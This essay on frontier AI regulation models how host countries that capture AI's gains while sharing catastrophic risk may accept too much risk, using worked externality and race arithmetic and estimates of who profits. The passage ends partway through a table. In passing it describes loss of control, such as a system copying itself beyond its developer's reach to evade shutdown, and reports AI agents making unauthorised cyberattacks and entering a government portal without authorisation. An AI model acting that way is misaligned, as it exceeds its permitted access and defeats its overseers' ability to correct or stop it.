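# Nationally Captured Gains and Globally Shared Risks in Frontier AI Regulation

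## Who develops frontier AI, who gains from it and who bears the risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build the leading ones, and those companies, their shareholders and the governments that tax them collect much of the profit. But a catastrophe caused by a frontier system could also harm people in countries that had no part in building it. Much of the debate over AI regulation therefore concerns incentives, particularly whether a government that hosts frontier developers and puts its own residents first will accept more risk than is best for the world.

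### Where the developers are

General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can afford that, and most of them are in the United States or China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 50 of the notable AI models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

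These counts are rough because the research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand and counts a model for a country if even one of its authors works there. The web edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59 models for the United States and 35 for China. The World Bank used Epoch AI's data up to May 2026 and put the American share at 50%, the Chinese share at 24% and the British share, the third largest, at 5.2%, according to VnEconomy's *Các mô hình AI trên thế giới*.

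A model can also be notable without being near the frontier, so capability rankings are more relevant. In late November 2026, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* equates this gap to a lag of up to nine months. Eight months earlier, the gap looked much smaller. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gave the top American model a lead of 2.7%. The two figures are not on the same scale, but the difference between them is a reason not to treat any gap as settled.

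At the end of 2026, there are two host countries, the United States and China, meaning states where frontier developers are based and whose governments can regulate them directly. All others are non-host states. Some of these have capable developers, but according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power (a state of considerable but not dominant weight) can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own. A few non-host states have another kind of leverage. Taiwan, for example, is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

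### What a host government can do

A host government has the developer's offices, staff and computers within its jurisdiction, so it can act on a system before anyone abroad has used it. It can require a licence, test a model before release, demand audits, order a shutdown, and decide which foreigners get access. In the United States, most of these measures are only voluntary or proposed in bills.

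Testing is the furthest along. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. Under the order, the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The American AI Security Act, a bill of 10 November, would make reviews by the National Security Agency compulsory. Audits rest on a voluntary accord that the heads of six large technology companies signed with President Trump in September, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

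A shutdown order is the clearest example of a measure that only a host country could enforce. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or stop a system whose training used more than $100 million of computing. A revenue test would also apply to operators that offer such a system to others. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Both parties in Congress have shown interest in such measures, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave their scope and timing uncertain.

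The American government has already used its power to control access to frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) calls the step legally novel because the department treated access to a model as an export. Two weeks after the order, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and by 1 July it had lifted the controls (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

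The legal basis for the block was weak. Export control experts doubted that the rules cover remote access, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that the difficulty arises because the models stay in the United States while customers all over the world use them through the cloud. This arrangement also gives the United States control over foreign access. Foreign governments had no comparable means of restoring the service, and Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, see the episode as a reminder of how much other countries depend on American decisions.

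Procurement gives the government a softer way to influence AI developers. Earlier in 2026 the US government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But the government is a small customer. According to the policy chapter of the Stanford HAI survey, it spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

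China's government can be tougher on its companies. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, it broke up technology firms, including Alibaba, in a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that wiped out trillions of dollars in share value.

Non-host states can still set conditions for sale in their own markets, and a market as large as the European Union's gives those conditions some force. Smaller states mostly follow rules set by others. A state that shuts a foreign system out of its market loses the benefits without gaining much protection, since it has no authority over what the developer trains or runs elsewhere.

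### Externalities and catastrophes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies to AI the economic concept of an externality, a cost or benefit for a third party who takes no direct part in the activity that causes it. When the decision-maker is a government, the third parties are mainly foreigners. For example, if smoke from a power station makes citizens downwind ill, their government has reason to make the owner fit a filter. It has less reason to do so if the people downwind live across the border, because it does not count their interests in the same way.

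Gains and risks are also divided this way within the host country. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies keep the private gains from frontier development but do not factor the costs of catastrophic risk into their decisions about release and scale. A host government can correct this for its own residents and still leave people in other countries exposed to the risk.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, a system might copy itself to computers beyond its developer's reach and keep working after the developer tried to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though AI agents have since carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Loss of control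 would not necessarily kill everyone, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes of very different severity, including the lasting marginalisation of humanity.

Severity matters here because some disasters would spare part of the world. A sub-extinction catastrophe kills or impoverishes very many people, but humanity survives. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small group using AI to engineer a pathogen that overwhelms health systems globally. Extinction-level harm is human extinction or an equally permanent and complete loss for every country, such as AI systems holding all power with no nation ever able to recover it.

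Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely either is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the typical median forecast for extinction at around 5%, and cites data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate survey of 272 experts, put the probability of catastrophic harm above 10% for several risks, even assuming practical countermeasures. Many specialists therefore take the danger seriously, but their estimates are informed opinions about unprecedented events and are too uncertain to establish how much caution is warranted.

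### The argument and the main reply to it

With these terms in place, the case for expecting too much risk from a host country has four premises.

1. The host country keeps most of the economic gain from frontier AI.
2. Part of the strategic gain consists in being ahead of rivals.
3. The harm of a catastrophe would spread over the world.
4. Governments weigh mainly the gains and losses of their own residents.

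The national optimum, the speed and risk of development that would be best if only the host country's residents counted, is therefore riskier than the global optimum, which would be best if everyone counted equally. If a country receives a larger share of the gains than of the harm, a little more speed can be worth the risk for that country but not for the world. Rivalry widens the difference because the host counts its lead as a gain, while a global account also counts the rival's loss. Even a government that was not reckless and served its citizens faithfully would choose the national optimum.

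Economists since Arthur Pigou, in the 1920s, have used externalities to explain why private decisions produce too much pollution. The theory of global public goods applies the same reasoning to states. A global public good is a benefit from which no country can exclude another, such as the eradication of smallpox, and each country is tempted to leave others to provide it. Safety from an AI catastrophe is such a good, because the danger reaches everyone no matter who builds the system. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes this point about existential risk.

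Writing on AI governance took up the idea in political terms. The Just Security essay, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, says the tragedy is that those best able to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those with the most interest are the least able. It explains this by corporate profit and the fear that strict rules would drive innovation abroad, so its argument overlaps with the four premises but doesn't depend on all of them.

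Each premise is open to doubt. The premise that the host keeps most of the economic gain is in tension with the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), whose central message is that developing countries can benefit from AI without building the largest models, provided they adapt the tools to local needs. If users abroad collect much of the value, the host's share is smaller and the argument is weaker.

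The strategic premise has better support in how people in Washington talk. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, got no clear answer, and concluded that the implicit one was "the larger, the better". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she attributes much of this to anxiety and selective evidence about China. Her account explains why a government might race, but it does not establish that a longer lead is as valuable as officials think.

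According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), shared infrastructure, data flows and supply chains leave even well-governed states exposed to harm. In a small example from June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-statistics portal without authorisation, as described in UA.News' *Sztuczna inteligencja staje się zagrożeniem dla bezpieczeństwa narodowego* (2026). Exposure would still be uneven. A disaster might fall hardest on states with little capacity to oversee AI, or on the host itself, if its economy relied most on the failing systems. Then the host would have more reason for care than the argument assumes.

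Wilkinson and colleagues find that the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, which is consistent with the assumption that governments weigh mainly their own residents' interests. A more serious doubt is whether governments are in charge. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes private laboratories that increasingly rival states in power and reach. If these companies set the pace of development, the resulting risk may exceed even the level that would be best for the host country alone, and nobody would have properly considered the risk to its residents or to people abroad.

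The main reply is that although all four premises are true, they matter little in the worst case, because extinction would destroy every state, including the host. The catastrophe in the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) strikes all players alike, unlike a textbook externality, which harms outsiders. The host's residents would still be a minority of the dead, so an externality remains, but their own loss could be reason enough for caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that once a state judges the catastrophic risk high enough, pausing becomes its best response out of self-interest alone.

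The reply is limited because states may place the threshold differently, so that one finds it rational to pause while a laggard still sees more to gain from closing the gap. The reply also depends on the loss being total. In a catastrophe short of extinction, a host could keep its lead while other countries bore most of the damage.

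## How the national optimum departs from the global optimum

The illustrative model below, made for this text, shows how far the national optimum can lie from the global one. Its numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

### A model with one decision

Suppose that one government sets the speed of development, x. Each unit of speed brings the world a gain of B, so the total gain is Bx. Speed also makes a catastrophe more likely. The probability is kx², where k is a constant, so going twice as fast makes a catastrophe four times as likely. A catastrophe would cost the world D. The world's expected net gain is therefore:

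Bx − kx²D

As speed x increases, the gain grows at a rate of B and the expected loss at a rate of 2kDx. The gain grows faster until the two rates are equal at x = B/(2kD), the global optimum, after which the loss grows faster.

The host's government counts only its own residents. They receive the captured share of the gain, a, and bear the harm share of the loss, h, so their expected net gain is:

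aBx − hkx²D

This is largest at x = (a/h) × B/(2kD). In other words, the host chooses a/h times the global optimum.

Let B = 10, D = 100 and k = 0.25. The global optimum is a speed of 0.2, which carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The world gains 2 and expects to lose 1, for a net gain of 1. Suppose the host captures half of the gain (a = 0.5) and bears a quarter of the harm (h = 0.25), although the real values of both shares are uncertain. It then chooses a speed of 0.4, which carries a 4% risk. The world's gain doubles to 4, but its expected loss also rises to 4, so the net gain is zero.

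The host still has a good reason to go this fast, because raising speed from 0.2 to 0.4 increases its residents' net gain by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. The same increase makes the rest of the world worse off by 1.25, taking it from a net gain of 0.25 to a net loss of 1.

A strategic motive makes this worse. Suppose that speed also gives the host an advantage over other countries worth 2x, and that the others lose exactly what the host gains. Such an advantage is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on having more of it than others do. It adds nothing to the world's total, but the host counts it in full and picks a speed of 0.56. The risk is then about 7.8%, and the world is about 2.2 worse off than it would be with no development at all. The strategic gain affects the host's choice as much as a rise in its captured share from 0.5 to 0.7 would. A large enough strategic gain could push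 this effective share above 1, although the host's actual share of the economic gain can never exceed 1.

### What follows from the ratio

Ignoring the strategic gain, the host's departure from the global optimum depends only on a/h, the ratio of its share of the gain to its share of the harm. A country with 50% of the gain and 25% of the harm wants the same speed as a country with 2% of the gain and 1% of the harm. Both would go twice as fast as the global optimum, whatever the size of the catastrophe, D. Doubling D halves the global optimum and the host's choice alike, although a very large D would make both speeds very low.

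The world's loss, as a fraction of the best achievable net gain, is (a/h − 1)², so it grows slowly at first as a/h rises above 1. The world loses only 4% of that gain when a host's ratio is 1.2, but all of it when the ratio is 2. Showing that there is a serious problem therefore requires measuring how much larger a is than h, not just showing that it is larger.

If the host's share of the gain (a) equals its share of the harm (h), the national and global optima are the same. A host with 10% of each ignores 90% of both the gain and the possible harm, and the two errors cancel out.

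A host government that ignores effects on foreigners can also be too cautious, rather than reckless. Suppose a host captures 10% of the gain but bears 25% of the harm. It would choose a speed of 0.08, well below the global optimum, because its residents would be taking a risk for benefits that mostly go abroad. The world would forgo more than a third of the net gain available at the global optimum.

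In this respect AI differs from carbon emissions, the best-studied case of countries counting only their own share of a global harm. *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (Kotchen 2016) models each country as keeping the whole benefit of its own emissions (a = 1) and suffering only part of the damage (h < 1), so every country emits too much. The US government put the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2015 at $40, of which, by Kotchen's breakdown, only about $4.24 fell on the United States. With AI, the direction of the departure from the global optimum is less certain, because users abroad also benefit from systems the host country builds.

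Kotchen also distinguishes countries from individual people and companies. A single emitter suffers almost none of the damage it causes, so it has almost no reason to hold back. A country suffers some of the damage and will restrain itself to that extent. The same is true of a host government. In the worked example, it bears a quarter of the harm, and that share is the only reason it limits its speed to 0.4.

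Non-host states, by contrast, prefer a speed below the global optimum. Across all countries, the captured shares add up to 1, and so do the harm shares. If one country has a larger share of the gain than of the harm, at least one other must have a smaller one. For example, a non-host state with a thousandth of the gain (a = 0.001) and a hundredth of the harm (h = 0.01) prefers a speed of 0.02, a tenth of the global optimum. At the global optimum, it would gain 0.002 and expect to lose 0.01. Without compensation, any state whose captured share is less than half its harm share would prefer no frontier AI to frontier AI at the globally optimal speed.

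A non-host state that calls for a slowdown is no more impartial than a host that resists one, because each is seeking its own national optimum. If the host is developing AI too fast, some slowdown would bring it closer to the global optimum, but the full slowdown that the non-host state wants would go past it.

| Whose optimum | a | h | Speed | Risk of catastrophe | World's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
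| The world as a whole | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1% | 1 |
| Host | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 4% | 0 |
| Host with a strategic gain of 2x | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 7.8% | −2.2 |
| Host that captures little | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.16% | 0.64 |
| Non-host state | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01% | 0.19 |

### An externality is not the same as a race

Discussions of AI policy often conflate externalities with races. The gap between a host's optimum and the world's is an externality, and it exists even if there is only one host and it has no rivals. A race needs at least two parties, each of which gains by arriving first and can go faster by taking less care. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly describes racing as prioritizing being first to build the technology over reducing risk. In the example with the strategic gain, the other countries lose ground but don't respond. If they sped up in response, there would be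 a race as well as an externality.

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, gives an example from ordinary regulation of an externality turning into a competition. Ireland offered technology companies low taxes and light rules. It gained well-paid jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore much of the cost. At first Ireland was the only source of the externality, but then Luxembourg and the Netherlands began to compete by matching its terms.

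The two-player model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* allows a cleaner separation. Deploying an advanced AI system costs I, the system is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe each player loses D. The model then asks how valuable the system has to be before deployment makes sense. When the winner takes the whole prize, there are three answers:

- A planner who counts both players' losses waits until the value reaches (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.
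- A player who counts only its own loss, and has no rival to worry about, waits until it reaches (I + (1 − π)D)/π.
- A player in a race deploys as soon as it reaches I/π.

With I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.9, the three thresholds are about 33, 22 and 11. The externality lowers the threshold from 33 to 22, and the race lowers it from 22 to 11. The paper argues that if a leader could verify that its rival was far behind, the pressure to deploy first would disappear and the leader would go back to weighing its own gains and losses. Its threshold would then rise to 22. But it would still deploy too early for the world, because monitoring a rival gives it no reason to count anyone else's losses.

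The two problems also call for different remedies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives five conditions for a coordination failure of the kind found in arms races, including that there are several independent actors and that all of them would do better if all cooperated. A single host meets neither of these two conditions. In the worked example, slowing down from 0.4 to 0.2 would leave its residents 0.25 worse off, so it has no reason to agree unless someone makes up the loss. Kotchen finds the same difficulty with emissions, where moving to the efficient level can leave a country worse off unless another country pays it. Racers, by contrast, may all gain from mutual restraint, but none can trust the others to keep to it.

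An agreement between the United States and China could therefore end the race between them and still leave the world with too much risk. Suppose that together they captured 80% of the gain and bore 40% of the harm. If they cooperated perfectly but counted only gains and harms to their own residents, they would choose twice the globally optimal speed.

### Do governments count only their own residents?

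The analysis so far assumes that a government gives no weight to people abroad, and official rules for judging policies come close to this. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, which British officials must use to appraise major spending and should use for regulations, defines a proposal's social value as its value to "residents of the United Kingdom". In the United States, regulatory policy has traditionally considered only domestic effects, according to the Mercatus Center's *Why Conservatives and Libertarians Should Think Globally about Environmental Policy*.

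American practice has changed more than once, however. When Kotchen wrote in 2016, federal agencies were using the worldwide figure of $40 for carbon, and several other governments also counted worldwide damage when they judged their own policies. The Environmental Protection Agency openly counted harm to foreigners in a major decision when it estimated that its plan to limit power plant emissions would bring global benefits of $20 billion a year by 2030. Americans would have received only about $2 billion of that if their share of the benefits matched their share of the $40.

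In 2023 the White House budget office extended the idea to other regulations when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on weighing costs and benefits. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the revision still focused mainly on American citizens and residents. But it also let agencies count effects on noncitizens living abroad in some cases, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In January 2025 the White House ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version. Whom to count is therefore a policy choice, and the larger host country, which can publish such rules and change them by decree, currently favours its residents. These rules cover regulations, so a president deciding how fast the country should develop AI need not follow them.

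A country can also benefit from counting effects on foreigners. Kotchen shows that a country may do better for its own residents by acting on the global cost of carbon if others respond by cutting their emissions too, or if countries deal with each other repeatedly and can reward restraint. *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the draft circular, accepts that a global figure may make international agreements more likely, but warns that negotiation and compliance are uncertain and recommends that the main analysis cover only people in the United States. Resources' *The Strategic Costs of Carbon Emissions* treats the legal case for counting only domestic effects as sound. For AI, the self-interested argument depends on whether other countries could offer the host anything in return, and most non-host states have no frontier development of their own to slow down.

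Foreign aid is a more direct test, because it gives residents' money to people abroad. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (2026), states in an impact assessment that the primary purpose of its aid is to reduce poverty. But the amount is small and falling. As foreign secretary, Cooper (2026) told Parliament in *Official Development Assistance Programme Allocations 2026 to 2029* that aid would fall to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for more defence spending, and would return to 0.7% when public finances allowed. Even supporters of aid appeal to national interest. UK Parliament's *UK Aid and Development Assistance in a Fracturing World* recommends that the government put more emphasis on how aid benefits Britain as well as its partners.

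Trade and alliances are weaker evidence of concern for foreigners than they seem. If a disaster abroad would ruin the host's customers and suppliers, part of that harm reaches the host's own residents, so it should already be counted in h. Counting allies' welfare does depart from the premise, but it helps only if the allies gain less relative to their harm than the host does, and it does nothing for countries outside the alliance. Allies also cannot rely on being counted. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models at first made no exception for them.

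Public opinion might slow a host down without making it less self-interested. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites American polling in which 64% of respondents thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost all economically relevant work, should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These respondents may have been thinking mainly of their own safety. If their government followed their wishes, it would slow development toward the American national optimum, and foreigners would benefit incidentally.

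All this evidence supports a modest version of the premise, in which governments give foreigners some weight, but far less than they give residents. Almost all of it is British and American, so it does not show how China's government weighs people abroad.

Even a small weight on foreigners' welfare can make a big difference. Suppose that the host in the worked example, without the strategic gain, valued gains and losses to foreigners at a tenth of those to its own residents. Its speed would fall from 0.4 to about 0.34 and the risk from 4% to about 2.9%, and the world would recover roughly half of the net gain it loses when the host ignores foreigners. At a weight of one hundredth, the world would recover only about 8%. We can't tell from aid budgets which weight is closer to the truth, because a government may feel more obliged to avoid endangering foreigners than to give them money.

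### Limits of the model

The exact a/h rule depends on risk rising with the square of speed. If risk rose with the cube, a host whose share of the gain was twice its share of the harm would still go faster than the global optimum, but by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2.

In the model, the only way to be safer is to go slower, but real governments can also fund safety research and testing. If a host funds this work by itself and its residents receive only a quarter of the protection, it will spend too little, even if a equals h. Equal shares therefore remove the gap in speed but not in safety spending.

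A larger problem is that nobody knows k. A host that thinks the danger is half as great as it really is will go twice as fast as it otherwise would. In the worked example, a host with equal shares and this mistaken belief would pick 0.4, the same as the host that ignores foreigners. So it is hard to tell from a government's behaviour alone whether it is selfish or just optimistic. The distinction matters because better evidence of danger would fully correct the optimist but leave the selfish host going twice as fast as the global optimum.

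The model also simplifies the danger by using a single probability and a single loss. *Against racing to AGI* describes several independent catastrophic risks, including deliberate misuse of AI systems that work as intended, and points out that a society could prevent a given kind of disaster for years and then suffer it when technology or institutions change. The shares a and h may differ between kinds of disaster, so a host could be too bold about some risks and too cautious about others.

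Finally, the model assumes a single decision-maker, whereas real policy comes out of bargaining among agencies, legislators and companies. A company's owners can have a far higher ratio of gain to harm than their country does. Lancieri and colleagues report that American technology companies used the fear of losing an innovation race to press California's governor into vetoing a bill on AI safeguards in 2024. Such pressure could push a host's speed above even its national optimum.

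## How much of the economic value the host country keeps

The share of frontier AI's economic value that the host country captures, a, partly determines how far its choice departs from the global optimum. No statistical office publishes a figure for a, so estimating it requires tracing that value to the people who receive it, including staff, shareholders, suppliers, taxpayers and users.

Most of the evidence concerns the United States, and the best financial evidence concerns one company, Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before listing on the stock market. Its listing in November 2026 was the first by a major frontier developer, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

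### Innovators usually keep little

Historically, companies that develop a new technology have kept very little of its value. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimates the profits that American businesses outside farming made from their innovations. NBER's summary of the research, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, puts these profits at about 2.2% of the benefit to society in the postwar period. Innovators start with about 7% of the benefit, but their share shrinks as their advantage wears off.

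Nordhaus used the estimate to question share prices during the dot-com boom. He imagined a "new economy" that made up 5% of output and whose productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year. If its entrepreneurs kept 90% of the resulting benefit, their companies would gain about $6 trillion in value, close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000. That 90% share is hard to believe when the usual figure is about 2%. High share prices for AI companies call for the same caution, because they reflect how much investors expect the companies to keep, and investors can be wrong.

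Nordhaus's 2.2% is not an estimate of a. It divides the benefit between innovators and everyone else, and many of the others live in the innovator's own country. The captured share combines both groups:

a = sp + (1 − s)u

Here s is the fraction of the total gain that goes to producers, meaning developers and their suppliers. The host's residents receive a fraction p of the producers' gain and a fraction u of the users' gain. If s is 0.022 and u is 0.3, the host's share of the total gain, a, is 0.31 when p is 0.8 and 0.30 when p is 0.5. When producers keep as little as they have in the past, a is almost the same as the host's share of the users' gain.

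The early figures for generative AI fit the historical pattern well, although frontier AI could break it because so few companies can afford to build it. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay for something and its actual price. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year. Even if all of this had been profit, it would have been about 7% of the total when added to the consumer surplus.

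The companies' share has probably grown since then. Anthropic's revenue alone rose from $386 million in 2024 to more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But most of that revenue came from businesses, and the consumer surplus figure leaves out what businesses gain.

### Profits, pay and taxes

Anthropic has had little profit to divide so far. It had operating losses of $8.06 billion in 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The Business Times reported that the company earned an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but lost another $567 million in the third.

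The company's net loss was far larger, at $80.75 billion for the first half of 2026. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that most of this loss came from a rise in the company's value. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into its shares, so the notes rose in value with the shares. The accounts record that rise as a loss to the company, but it was a gain to the investors who held the notes.

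A company without profits can still pay its staff well. Since a counts residents and not citizens, the American share includes the salary of an Indian engineer in San Francisco but not the pay of staff abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic planned to triple its international workforce, with more than 100 new posts in Dublin, London and Zurich and a first Asian office in Tokyo, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Only part of the staff's pay is a gain from AI, because most of them could have earned good salaries elsewhere.

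The host country taxes profits, pay and capital gains. A developer with operating losses is likely to owe little tax on profits, so for now the United States probably collects more from employees and investors than from the company.

### Shareholders

The known large shareholders in Anthropic are mostly American. Amazon owns close to 11% and Alphabet, Google's parent, nearly 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). The seven co-founders have about 1.3% each. Together these holdings make up about 30% of the company. But Amazon and Alphabet have shareholders all over the world, so some of their gain goes abroad.

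Foreign governments hold stakes too. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, invested in Anthropic before its Nasdaq listing and plans to keep its stake, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A state can therefore receive part of the profit without hosting a frontier developer.

How much a foreign investor gains depends on when they bought. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering consisted of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about 6% of the company. A foreigner who bought at that price paid for all the profits that investors expected, so the gain up to then belonged to earlier investors. Buyers in the offering still gained, because the price closed at $97.17 on the first day, which made their shares worth about $16 billion more than they had paid.

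A foreign fund could own a large part of an AI company's earnings and still have very little say over how fast the company develops AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, describes a special share that gives the co-founders' company 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders but no right to profit. Most of Anthropic's board answers to a separate trust.

### Suppliers at home and abroad

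Computing is the largest expense. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on it in the first half of 2026, more than half of its revenue, and has committed nearly $900 billion to future computing. Much of this money goes first to American cloud companies. Amazon and Google also earn fees as distributors, handling 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and keeping about 16% of that revenue, or $351 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

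Some of the value leaves the country when the cloud companies buy chips. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which are all American companies. But most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan, and IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns of this in its prospectus. The Taiwanese factories depend on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory.

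A payment to a foreign supplier is larger than the supplier's gain. If a factory spends $90 on materials, machines and labour to make a chip that it sells for $100, its owners gain $10. The suppliers in this chain have few competitors and can charge well above cost, so their gain is probably substantial. Developers' accounts do not show how much of each payment is the supplier's gain, so the foreign share of producers' gains is a matter of judgement.

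### Households that use AI

The best study of what users gain covers only Americans. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used online choice experiments with representative samples of American adults to find out how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. Between the surveys in July 2025 and March 2026, the average rose from $98 to $124.50, and the number of adult users grew from 98 million to 115 million. Multiplying the average by 12 months and by the number of users gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion.

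The median was $11.40 in March 2026, less than a tenth of the average, so a minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, which may make the estimate too high. The question covered chatbots in general, including free and older ones, so the answers don't isolate the value added by the newest frontier models. In an update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* found that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026 and that user growth had become the main source of new surplus.

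There is much less evidence on the value to users abroad, though there are many of them. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude, Anthropic's model, came from outside the United States in September 2025, and use per person was higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in the United States. Yet the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales that year, according to a Reuters report on the prospectus. The two figures are compatible because consumers provide little of the revenue. Subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025, while customers who pay by usage brought in about $3.8 billion.

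If every unit of consumer use were worth the same, Americans would receive about 20% of the surplus from Claude's consumer products. But users in poorer countries have less money, so they would probably accept less to give Claude up. If use abroad is worth half as much in dollars as the same amount of American use, the American share rises to 33%, and if it is worth a third as much, to 43%.

The host country's share is larger when measured in dollars than in wellbeing, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A free tutor may be worth $20 a month to a family in Nairobi and $200 to a family in Boston, even if it helps both children equally.

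### Firms that adopt AI

Productivity gains could eventually be the largest item, and they are the hardest to measure. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart's 2026 testimony to a US Senate committee, describes trials and surveys in customer support, software development, legal analysis and several other kinds of work. Economists long struggled to find these gains in national statistics. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the American data. He believes the revised data show signs of a boost from AI, but he does not consider the question settled.

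Forecasts of the economic gain from AI differ greatly. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.71% over ten years. Goldman Sachs has forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.5 percentage points a year. If the higher forecast is right, the firms that use AI will gain far more than its developers earn in profit, and the host country's share will depend mainly on where those firms and their customers are.

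The American share of these gains could be close to two-thirds if they follow spending on AI, as with Anthropic's sales, but would be about a quarter if they follow the size of economies. Both are rough guides. Spending is probably the better one today, but the American share should move towards a quarter as adoption spreads. This is the World Bank's point when it argues that countries can benefit from AI without building it.

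A gain that starts in one country can end up in another. A Japanese carmaker that designs cars more cheaply with an American model may cut its prices, passing some of the benefit to American drivers. Likewise, an American software company may pass its savings on to customers in Brazil.

### An account of 100 dollars

Suppose that American frontier systems create $100 of value in a year. The amounts are round numbers for illustration. The 45% for firms is roughly midway between the two guides above, and the 30% for households is based on the assumption that use abroad is worth a little more than half as much as use at home.

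| Who gains | World | Host's share | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of developers, cloud companies and chip designers | $10 | 80% | $8 |
| Their staff and the tax authorities | $5 | 80% | $4 |
| Suppliers abroad | $5 | 0% | $0 |
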